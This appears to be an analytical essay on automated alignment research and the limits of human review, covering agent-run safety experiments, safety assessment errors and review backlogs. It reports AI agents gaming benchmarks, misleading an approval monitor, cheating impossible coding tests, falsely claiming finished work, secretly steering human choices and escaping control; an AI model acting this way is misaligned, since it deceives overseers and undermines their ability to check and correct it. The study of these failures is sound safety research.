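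For each failure, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The method with the highest score beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The researchers then used the hidden benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to study further, and tested these with Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents new scenarios and converses with the model under test. Petri played no part in choosing the methods, so its results are the evidence least biased by how the methods were chosen. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used. However, agents that optimised only one benchmark did not find a method that worked more widely.

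The ten winning models behaved more safely, but all of them became worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. None of these drops was statistically significant on its own, but drops in all ten models are unlikely to be chance. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's performance in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. But according to their appendix, the samples were so small that a method could pass unless performance fell by more than about 11 to 13 points.

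### Testing without reading everything

The agents produced far more methods than people could have checked by rerunning them, so people checked the benchmarks used to test them instead. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 answers from models. Each failure needed three to five benchmarks for scoring and one that was kept hidden, so they must have read at least 2,000 to 3,000 items across the ten failures. They would have had to read the same amount if the agents had proposed 16,000 methods. Review capacity therefore limits how many problems people can set, but not how many solutions the agents can try.

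A separate program then scored every trained model. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions, and the operating system blocked their access to the hidden data.

An agent could raise its scores by copying answers from a better model, so a monitor running Claude Opus 4.8 read the agent's code before any training began. The monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data, or training data from the agent itself or from any larger model. If the agent changed the code after approval, it had to apply again.

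The agent also had to write a "mini-paper" before it saw any results. The paper had to explain the reasons for the method, cite at least five earlier works, and describe the data and the exact training procedure. Another monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way, or if the paper left out something a reader would need to repeat the experiment. The system then froze the paper and published it word for word with the result. Chen and colleagues did this so that an agent could not invent a neater explanation after seeing the result.

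Mini-papers let people read selectively. Someone who wants to know what worked can start with the ten winning papers and leave the other 1,591 for later. The reasoning in a frozen paper can still be wrong. A method gets the same score even if it works for reasons its author never thought of. People who need to know why it works, perhaps to predict whether it will still work on a much more capable model, need more than the score.

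After each run, another monitor searched the agents' records, including their reasoning, for cheating. It flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, which exploits the same noise that makes the best scores too high. In ten, it had built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it had tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. A few cases involved more than one of these. One lucky resubmission reached the top three methods for the failure it targeted, but no flagged method won.

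The monitor counts only the cheating it detects, so the true rate may be higher than 2.4%. Chen and colleagues add that these agents did not try very hard to avoid detection. An agent that pursued a high score more aggressively might tamper with the scoring itself.

### What people's ideas added

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. All the researchers had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

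The agents were also cheaper than the researchers. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processors it used for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 one researcher would earn in eight hours.

Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A few rounds of revision might have rescued some of these ideas. Chen and colleagues also point out that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas with more time and stronger incentives.

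Another experiment gave the human ideas a fairer chance. In 30 new runs, the agents started from a person's idea and could improve it or eventually drop it. In another 30, they chose their own direction. The two sets ended with similar scores. For problems with good benchmarks, then, a researcher's initial idea seems to matter little once agents can try, measure and change it. However, both sets of agents had read the same published research, so people's ideas were helping them either way.

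Most of the agents' methods were variations on known approaches. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from earlier research. For power seeking, 95% relied on preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones. Scores kept rising even as the range of ideas narrowed slightly. When Chen and colleagues made agents propose more novel methods, the resulting model did much better in the Petri audit on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. These results support a modest version of Anthropic's claim about research taste, that volume can replace a feel for which version of a known method will work best. The study gives less reason to think volume can replace the insight that leads to a new method.

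### Training a stronger model

All of these methods came from a strong AI working on much weaker models. To keep pace with AI development, automated alignment research will also have to work on models at least as capable as the researcher. In an early attempt at this, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general index of AI capabilities (158 against 156). The unfinished model had received some early training that included alignment data, but not most of the released model's alignment training.

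Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures at once, as measured by Petri audits. The rules excluded methods that made any one failure significantly worse, made the trained model refuse more harmless requests or made it more aware that it was being tested. To keep the experiments cheap, Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 examples, while published training recipes for open models have used hundreds of thousands or more.

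The result is impressive after the April method's failure on Claude Sonnet 4, but the gap between 65% and 72% probably understates the difference between the two models. Sonnet 5 chose its solution using scores from the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, whereas Petri was an independent check in the main study. The audit also covered only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, while full alignment training must address many others. Chen and colleagues say the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment. They did not test whether the improvements in their study would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

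They also expect progress to slow as the failures get harder. An agent with 48 hours and 30-minute experiments can try dozens of methods, but some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. If one experiment takes two days, the same agent can try only one method. Work on AI capabilities may get quicker feedback and advance faster than alignment research. Some failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in earlier models for anyone to measure. Agents have nothing to optimise until somebody notices such a failure and builds a test.

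## The case that human judgement limits automated alignment research

The agents that Chen and colleagues studied could improve a model once somebody had built a test for its flaw. But people have only indirect evidence for judging whether a very advanced AI is safe to release, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could lead people to misjudge its safety badly. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which reports the same experiments as Chen and colleagues, cites this argument when it warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

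Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents are not trying to sabotage the work. Even so, people and agents together may fail to find a way to align the next AI system. In that case, people will know they have failed and can decline to release it. It would be worse if the research looked convincing but contained serious mistakes that nobody noticed, because people would then release a dangerous system believing it was safe.

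### Judging whether the next system is safe

Bowkis and colleagues picture AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the last. Agents of one generation work with people to align the next. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of how likely the new agent is to be free of hidden aims. If that probability is high enough, people deploy the new agent and it helps align its successor. A mistaken assessment can therefore make later ones less reliable.

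The assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated. If people give each of a hundred systems a 1% chance of having hidden aims, about one should have them.

Some of the work behind an assessment is what Bowkis and colleagues call crisp, meaning that experts can readily agree on whether it is right, as they can with the proof of a theorem. Fuzzy tasks have no clear success criteria, but people can still be good at judging them. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. The problem is hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

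Adding reviewers is less useful when their errors are systematic. Suppose nine reviewers each have a 60% chance of judging a paper correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 73% of the time, and adding reviewers will improve on that. If all nine are wrong because they share a false belief, adding a tenth who also holds it will not help.

Bowkis and colleagues think two such tasks are especially important in a safety assessment. One is deciding how much a result reveals about how an AI will behave when the stakes are real, and the other is combining many results into one estimate. Even work that looks crisp involves judgement. For example, an agent that tries to provoke a model into misbehaving has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a situation that might bring them out, and decide whether an ambiguous response counts. The person who relies on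 its report may know nothing about those choices.

### Errors that pass review

In the simpler of the two failures that Bowkis and colleagues describe, reviewers accept a wrong result. People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an AI's mistakes would be harder to find.

Training can only teach an agent to avoid mistakes that people notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers can recognise 90 of them. If developers train it on the reviewers' judgements until those 90 disappear, its work will be much better, but the reviewers will no longer catch any of its mistakes. They would learn very little from clean reviews about the ten kinds that remain.

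Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, like giving a test file a name that lets the model under test infer its purpose. Some of these would be easy to fix once noticed, but others may be subtler. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from faint clues, so they might also detect a test in ways no reviewer would check for.

A different problem would arise if a correct solution depended on arguments people can't follow. A very capable agent might use unfamiliar concepts, or rely on patterns learned from more data than anyone could read. Reviewers could not find an error in such an argument however long they spent on it.

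All three problems would remain if agents wrote only ten papers, because they come from how the agents learn and reason. Reviewers would have more time for each paper, which might help them spot some of the strange mistakes. But the extra time would not help much if the ten were the most convincing of ten thousand drafts, because choosing them that way would itself favour errors that people miss.

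Agents that share training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are also likely to make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes would affect a set of ten papers too, but a larger set has far more possible connections to examine. Ten papers form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500.

Only the remaining reason is about volume itself. More papers contain more errors, people may hurry to keep up, and a large body of evidence can hide more complicated connections. The paper's abstract lists only the other four reasons. So limiting how much agents write would ease the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe but not solve it.

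Bowkis and colleagues argue for these differences mainly from how agents work, and do not measure how often reviewers miss an AI's errors compared with a person's. They do cite evidence that current models misreport their work. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme test, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. They expect errors to become harder to catch as people give agents work that is harder to verify.

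In Anthropic's study of weak-to-strong supervision, researchers devised the measure of success and the agents only tried to improve their scores on it. If agents also designed the measures, a hidden flaw in one could carry over to every later method that scored well on it.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

Reviewers could check every paper correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion by combining the papers badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent has no hidden aims. Together they look very reassuring, but all ten may depend on the same theory of AI behaviour. If that theory is wrong, the evidence is much weaker than it looked.

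An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. If each of ten papers independently has a 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten mislead is 0.2^10, or about 1 in 10 million. If the papers instead share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten mislead when it is false, that chance rises to about 5%, nearly 500,000 times higher.

| Evidence | Chance that every paper misleads |
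|---|---|
| Ten independent papers | about 1 in 10 million |
| Ten papers that share the assumption | about 5% |
| A hundred papers that share the assumption | about 5% |
| Ten papers, only five of which share it | about 1 in 60,000 |

Papers that share the assumption can each have the same 20% chance of misleading as independent papers, with 5 percentage points coming from the assumption and the rest from the paper's own flaws. A reviewer who checked the papers one at a time would therefore see no difference between the dangerous set and the independent one.

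Writing ninety more papers that rest on the same assumption would hardly reduce the risk, whereas replacing five of the original ten with papers that don't need it would make the risk about 3,000 times smaller. A few papers that rest on different assumptions can therefore be worth more to a safety assessment than many that share one. But people can only ask for such papers if they know which assumption to avoid.

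The 5% in this example is the chance that all the evidence is misleading. It is not the chance that the AI is dangerous, which also depends on how likely danger was before considering the evidence. An assessment could also go wrong if just the most important papers were mistaken.

Trusting AI research less would make people more cautious, but it would not correct the error of treating the papers as independent. If they raised each paper's chance of misleading from 20% to 50% but kept that assumption, they would put the chance that all ten mislead at about 1 in 1,000, which is still about fifty times too low. If they discounted the papers heavily enough to be safe, they would lose much of the benefit of having so many.

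Some shared assumptions are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique to look inside a model. Others may become apparent only when people consider several papers together. If you toss two fair coins and record how each lands and whether they match, any two of those three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Similarly, people who compare papers only in pairs could miss a connection among three.

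The connections between papers may also change as AI becomes more capable. Many papers might assume that a model cannot deliberately influence its own training. If a new model learned to do so, all of those papers could become unreliable at once, even those that were right about every earlier model.

Human researchers share assumptions too, and Bowkis and colleagues think other fields may have useful methods for handling this. Some safety engineers use Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each claim depends on the others. These would help people account for the connections they knew about. People could also base their assessment on fewer papers, but if an agent chose the papers, people would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having agents condense a body of research into a few new papers.

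### Learning from a mistake too late

Scientists have often made bad judgements and later corrected them. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to give up the idea. Physicists can often correct their mistakes through experiments, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that this works less well in fields like psychology, where it is harder to establish whether an idea is right.

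This kind of correction may fail in alignment because the decisive evidence can arrive too late. If an assessment is too optimistic, people may deploy a misaligned AI before they find the mistake, and the first clear sign that the assessment was wrong could be a catastrophe.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note to colleagues on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between safe feedback and direct feedback. Testing a drug in a petri dish is safe but may reveal little about its effect on patients, while giving it to patients reveals much more but may kill them. A developer who wants an AI to make money has reasonable options in between, such as training it to trade with pretend money and then with real money. Each stage measures success more directly, at a moderately higher risk. The note suggests that alignment may have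 no such middle stages, because nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the disaster and correct the training.

If so, research on making AI more capable could advance faster than research on making it safe, even if both used the same agents. Researchers can eventually test an idea for improving capabilities on a benchmark, but they may have no comparable way to test an idea for aligning a superintelligence until somebody builds one.

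Carlsmith agrees that people cannot safely test whether a superintelligence would take over the world if it had the chance. He still thinks experiments can be useful, because people often make good predictions about situations they haven't tested. For example, you can be confident that your friend Bob won't stab you with a butcher's knife even if you have never handed him one. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks only a direct test counts. It is less reassuring about an AI, because people's confidence in Bob draws on long experience with humans, and they have no such experience with superintelligences.

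There may also be more middle stages than the note suggests before an AI could do irreversible harm the first time it seriously misbehaves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes several incidents in 2026 in which companies temporarily lost control of AI agents. Agents tried to hack government websites and other companies, but people could contain the damage and learn from it, so trial and error can still correct some mistakes about systems like these. Bowkis and colleagues are right to worry about an AI that could do irreversible harm, but developers can learn a good deal from less capable systems first.

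### Choosing what to study

Agents can only investigate a question that somebody has stated clearly enough to work on. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that stating such questions is now the scarce part of alignment research. He expected AI to do nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months of March 2026. He thought that turning a vague worry into a precise question, or deciding which questions are worth pursuing, would take longer to automate.

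"Deceptive alignment", for instance, is roughly the worry that a model will pretend to share its developers' goals. To test for it, someone has to define it precisely enough to design an experiment and be confident that the experiment measures what people were worried about. An AI can suggest twenty definitions, but Africa thinks a person still has to recognise the right one. He guesses that AI help might double the speed of this work, and expects no dramatic change within 18 months (by about September 2027). Three of the five research programmes he considers have, by their own account, not yet found the right precise questions.

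If he is right, good judgement will become more valuable as research becomes cheaper. A researcher who picks a poor question could now waste the work of a thousand agents, rather than a few months of one person's time. Africa therefore recommends spending less on people who run experiments and more on senior researchers who choose them well.

He acknowledges that the evidence is thin, and he knows of no good benchmark for turning vague worries into precise questions. Bowkis and colleagues also regard steering research as a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise, but they thank him for his help with their paper, so his agreement is weaker support than a stranger's would be.

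Some other evidence supports this view. Two participants in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that AI would easily produce ideas but that telling good ones from bad would be harder. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two attempts to have agents write a paper good enough for a leading machine learning conference. Expert reviewers clearly rejected both papers and criticised the agents for relying on artificial datasets that were too small or on a few hand-picked examples. The agents had settled on a direction well before the evidence justified it. The agents' own reviews were also too lenient, and most gave a "weak reject". Two papers are a small sample, but choosing unsuitable data and committing too early are failures of the kind of judgement Africa has in mind.

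*rTaste* (2026) examines this judgement on a smaller scale. It asks agents to propose five inexpensive experiments based on a recent paper, then compares their expectations with the results. The agents were worse at judging their own proposals. On average, teams of agents did not propose measurably better experiments than a single agent using the same model, which is a reason to doubt that adding agents will make up for poor judgement.

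AI companies still seem to leave the most important choices to people. According to *rTaste*, the AI evaluation organisation METR looked at four leading companies and found no evidence that any relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets. Pistillo and colleagues also report that people set the broad direction of research and decide whether to release a model, but they expect companies to start delegating these decisions soon. In a recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful part left to a person was choosing the direction. That fits Africa's account, but it also shows that little else remains to automate.

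### Organisations that cannot keep up

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that structural barriers limit automated alignment research more than a lack of intelligence does, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up as AI becomes more capable, and so keep pace with the growing danger. Some researchers and forecasters make this assumption when they expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, once AI is capable enough to do it.

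An organisation can start a thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon, but it will need much longer to find people who can judge the results and to give somebody the authority to delay a release when the results are doubtful. If it begins this work only after the critical period has started, much of the period may be over before it is ready.

Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that sessions with Claude spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. As a rough illustration, if a research project spent the same share of its time waiting for people, infinitely fast agents would shorten it by only a fifth. Removing the waits would make it five times as fast, so companies have a strong incentive to remove people from the process. The real delay is probably smaller, because people may leave a session open while they do something else.

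The institutional argument gives more reason for hope than the claim that human judgement is systematically flawed. Companies and governments can hire and train reviewers before the most capable systems arrive. They could also use AI for some of the work, so a more intelligent system might remove part of the barrier. But a larger organisation would not necessarily make better assessments, because a well-staffed review committee could still approve a dangerous system if all its members accepted the same false assumption.

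### Watching without approving every step

People may be able to supervise research without delaying it. In 2025 Carlsmith suggested that a fully automated research process could continue while people evaluated its work and intervened only when they found a problem. They would have to find the problem before it was too late to act.

Reviewing an agent's actions after they happen can work well when the problem is visible in those actions. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. This did not require anyone to approve the agent's earlier steps. The delay would matter much more if the agent could do serious damage in that time.

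Ten otherwise sound papers that share a false assumption would not alert people in the same way. Each would pass its own review, so people monitoring the output would have no obvious reason to intervene. Someone would have to compare the papers to find the assumption they share, and the faster the agents worked, the more papers there would be to compare.

Carlsmith's arrangement could still help, because people who did not have to approve every experiment would have more time to look for shared assumptions. Research could continue while they looked, as long as the release was delayed until they had finished. He does not claim that watching alone is enough to judge whether a system is safe.

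Requiring human approval for the release would not guarantee that people had thought it through. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour a particular option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Unlike the agents Bowkis and colleagues have in mind, these were trying to influence people, and some people would presumably have chosen the same option anyway. Even so, Pistillo and colleagues have good reason to suggest testing the people who approve important decisions, by giving them some deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many they reject.

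People also judge research partly by what they know about its author, as Carlsmith notes. If they had strong evidence that an agent was careful and honest, they could reasonably trust some work they could not fully check. But if they trusted ten papers mainly because they trusted the agent that wrote them, their trust in all ten would depend on the same assumption about the agent.

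## How much research people can check

People can avoid relying on their trust in an agent by checking its papers themselves, but that takes time.

### Backlogs

Suppose agents finish *P* papers a week and people can review *C*. If *P* is larger than *C*, people review *C*/*P* of the papers, and the backlog grows by *P* − *C* every week. For example, if agents finish thirty papers a week and a group can thoroughly check five, the group will check a sixth of them and have a backlog of 1,300 after a year. Doubling the number of reviewers would only reduce the backlog to 1,040.

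Agents wrote 1,601 mini-papers for Chen and colleagues. If a person spent three hours on each, Leike's figure for one NeurIPS review, reading them all would take about 4,800 hours, or 2.7 working years of 1,800 hours. The agents spent at most 2,400 hours, about half as long, doing the research (five agents worked on each of ten failures for up to 48 hours).

Hiring more reviewers helps less than one might expect if the work keeps growing. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, measures the load on reviewers as the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes. If this load grows at a rate *g* each year and capacity stays fixed, the load will exceed capacity after

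*t* = ln(*s*) / ln(1 + *g*)

years, where *s* is capacity divided by load at the start. With growth of 30% a year, a group that starts with twice the capacity it needs will run out in 2.6 years. Doubling its capacity again would give it only another 2.6 years. If it could halve the growth rate instead, its original capacity would last about five years.

Naito has in mind fields where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices and scientific journals. An AI company decides how many agents to run, so it can stop producing papers it has no time to read. Its backlog is therefore partly a choice, though competition may make it hard to run fewer agents.

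### Reading a sample

People could also read a random tenth of the papers, which would give them a 10% chance of reading any particular flawed paper. If ten papers are flawed, the chance of reading at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. On average, though, they would read only one of the ten and leave the other nine in circulation.

These figures assume that readers spot every flaw in the papers they read. If they miss half of them, the chances fall to 5% and 40%. Reading more papers will not help if readers don't know how to recognise the flaw.

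Random samples are much better at showing whether a problem is common. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) want auditors to question researchers at AI companies about work they have accepted, to see whether the researchers understand it. They calculate how many audits this would take, and the same arithmetic applies to checking papers. If a share *f* of the papers is flawed, a random sample of *n* includes at least one flawed paper with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

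| Share of papers that are flawed | Sample for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If 5% of the papers are flawed, reading ninety at random would almost certainly turn up an example, whether the agents had written 1,601 papers or a million. At three hours each, that is 270 hours of reading. But to have a 99% chance of reading one particular flawed paper among the 1,601, people would have to read 1,585 of them. Random sampling can therefore reveal widespread carelessness, but it is a poor way to find a single mistaken result that a release depends on.

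### Reading, checking and using

The time a review takes depends on what people want to learn from it. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) divides the effort a check takes by how decisive it is, scored from 0 to 1. Experts may need months to check a major proof, but they can then be nearly certain whether it is right. A simulation may be easy to run and still prove little, because it leaves out the mechanism people care about.

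Suppose reviewers have 40 hours a week to check 20 claims. If a two-hour check settles each claim, they can verify all 20. If a check is only a quarter as decisive, so that each claim needs four checks, they spend eight hours per claim and can verify only five.

In the model by You and colleagues, rewards also shift towards making work look good as checks become rare, and beyond a certain point authors put no effort into being right. This result follows from simple assumptions about what authors want and is not evidence that scientists behave this way. However, an agent would have the same incentive if its developers trained it on the judgements of hurried reviewers.

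People can use a paper without checking it, or even reading it. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, argue that an unverified idea does no harm to science as long as everyone treats it as provisional. Once people rely on the idea for another claim or a decision, they build up what the paper calls verification debt. On this view, a backlog of unchecked work becomes dangerous when people use the work faster than they check it. If nobody ever reads the 1,591 mini-papers that didn't win, the main loss is whatever good ideas they contain.

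### More code for the same reviewers

Software companies provide good evidence of how much work people can check, because they record who reviewed each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging them into the shared code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

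The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44 pull requests in April 2026, compared with 21 a month in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of the new ones as written by AI. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that automated reviewers covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

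These percentages hide the fact that people were doing more reviewing than before. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | about 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | about 99 |

Reviews with comments rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests each person had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and the extra work received a quick approval or no human attention. Reviewers may have read some good changes carefully and approved them without comment, so counting comments probably understates how much people checked.

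Despite this, nothing obvious went wrong. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than a new feature. If the changes that people had stopped reviewing were full of serious mistakes, reverts should have become more common. He and his colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and that seems right.

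Merge and revert rates are weak evidence that the code was as good as before. A high merge rate means little if automated reviewers now approve the changes. Reverts include only the mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo, so they miss hidden security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. If the share of changes that are reverted stays the same while the number of changes triples, the number of reverts triples too.

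Errors in alignment research would give even less warning. A faulty program may crash or annoy a customer within days, but the first clear sign of a mistaken safety assessment could be a catastrophe. A low rate of withdrawn papers would therefore be weak evidence that the research was sound.

This was one company with unlimited access to AI tools, but Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects run by 224 organisations. They compared early 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written changes, with the nine months to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level on changes with no sign of AI use, and to 36% on changes with traceable AI use.

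Combining these figures suggests that the total number of comments stayed about the same or rose by up to 30%, while the amount of code nearly tripled. The estimate is rough because the first figure describes a typical contributor and the others pool all the changes. It is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that the number of comments per reviewer stayed flat.

People still reviewed most changes. At least one person other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI, the same share as in early 2024. People reviewed a smaller share of changes from accounts that used automation to submit 300 or more merged changes in a quarter. That share fell from about half in early 2024 to under 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

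### More code than finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examine how much of the code written with AI tools becomes finished software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, through three generations of these tools. Commits, which are changes saved to a project, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with agents that work on their own.

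The gains were smaller the closer the code got to users. According to Quartz (2026), conversational assistants increased lines of code by 741%, code submitted for review by 65%, and finished releases by 20%. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate rise in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

They attribute this to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means AI effort is a poor replacement for human effort. In a standard economic model that weights the two equally, doubling AI effort while human effort stays the same would raise output by 21%, and even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but the low ceiling comes from the low elasticity.

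Review is only one possible bottleneck. Someone also has to decide what to build and when to release it, and users have limited time for new apps. The study shows that writing code faster is not enough to produce much more software that people use, but it does not show how much adding reviewers would help.

### Seven hundred mathematical manuscripts

Mathematics should be a good field for checking AI research, since experts can usually agree on whether a proof is right. In 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. People set the objectives and combined the findings, but many AI agents searched for the solution with little human involvement. Mathematicians were still working through the long manuscript a month later, when OpenAI released more than 700 other manuscripts.

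Celik and Al-Hashimi report that these manuscripts covered 372 families of problems and were at different stages of verification. OpenAI later revised or withdrew some of them. The withdrawals show that some checking continued after publication, but calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many manuscripts people had examined closely, since errors in unread manuscripts would not be found.

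If each manuscript took an expert one week, checking 700 would take almost 16 working years. Mathematicians could share that work, and computers can check some proofs line by line. But with so many different problems, only a few people may be qualified to judge any particular manuscript, and they have their own research to do. Even after a computer verifies a proof, people must still confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem and work out why the result matters.

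A mathematician can safely ignore a manuscript unrelated to her work. If she uses a theorem from someone else's manuscript in her own proof, she has to check it or accept the risk that it is wrong and her proof fails. The backlog in mathematics should therefore do limited damage as long as readers can tell which results experts have verified.

### Conferences and patent offices

In peer review, submissions are growing faster than the time available to judge them. Naito cites an analysis of more than two million preprints (papers posted before peer review) in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on field and background. By another estimate he cites, AI alone wrote 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference.

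If each paper had four reviews and the AI-written ones were spread at random, 61% of papers would have had at least one AI-written review, so authors could not assume that four people had read their paper. Only about 0.2% of papers would have had no human reviewer.

Human reviewers can also miss errors that are easy to check. About one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS and by USENIX Security, a computer security conference, contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. Anyone can look up a reference in a minute or two, without understanding the paper. An invented reference is good evidence that nobody checked the bibliography, though it does not prove that the main result is wrong. Reviewers who miss invented references could easily miss a subtle flaw in an experiment.

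NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but does not expect them to verify every line, as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* points out. It adds that conferences have grown so fast that they match papers to reviewers automatically, and many reviewers are inexperienced or work in a different area. The problem is older than AI-written papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 publications and institutional records and concludes that trustworthy evaluation is now the binding constraint on scientific publishing. It also warns that papers becoming easier to write does not by itself prove that AI caused the rise in submissions.

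Patent offices provide more direct evidence of what happens when reviewers have less time. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they were allowed for each application. After a promotion, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Since the same people did the job before and after, lack of time explains this better than lack of ability.

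The number of patent applications can also rise far faster than an office can hire. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the jump to drafting with AI.

### Days of expert time for each paper

The closest evidence on AI research comes from the two rejected papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on running the underlying model. The experts who graded the agents' papers had written their own papers on the same questions, and these were still unpublished when the agents began. On a scale from 1 to 6, the experts gave one agent's paper a 2 and the other a 1.

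These experts had spent months on their own papers, so they could tell in detail whether an agent had made progress. They knew that an AI had written the papers they were judging and may have preferred their own approach, but the scores were too low for a small bias to explain. The result is somewhat reassuring about human judgement, because people who knew the subject well and had enough time could recognise bad research.

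Few people have both. Grading took experts days, which is why the study covers only two papers. An agent that wrote a paper every six days would produce about 60 a year. If an expert took three days to grade each one and did no research of her own, she could grade about 75 a year, enough to keep up with one agent but not two.

The agents' bad writing made their papers harder to check. The first versions were so obscure that the researchers asked for more accessible rewrites, and one reviewer still found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important". Both final papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, so an editor could have rejected them without reading them. Better writing would presumably reduce the time needed to check each paper, and bad writing may be one of the easier problems to fix.

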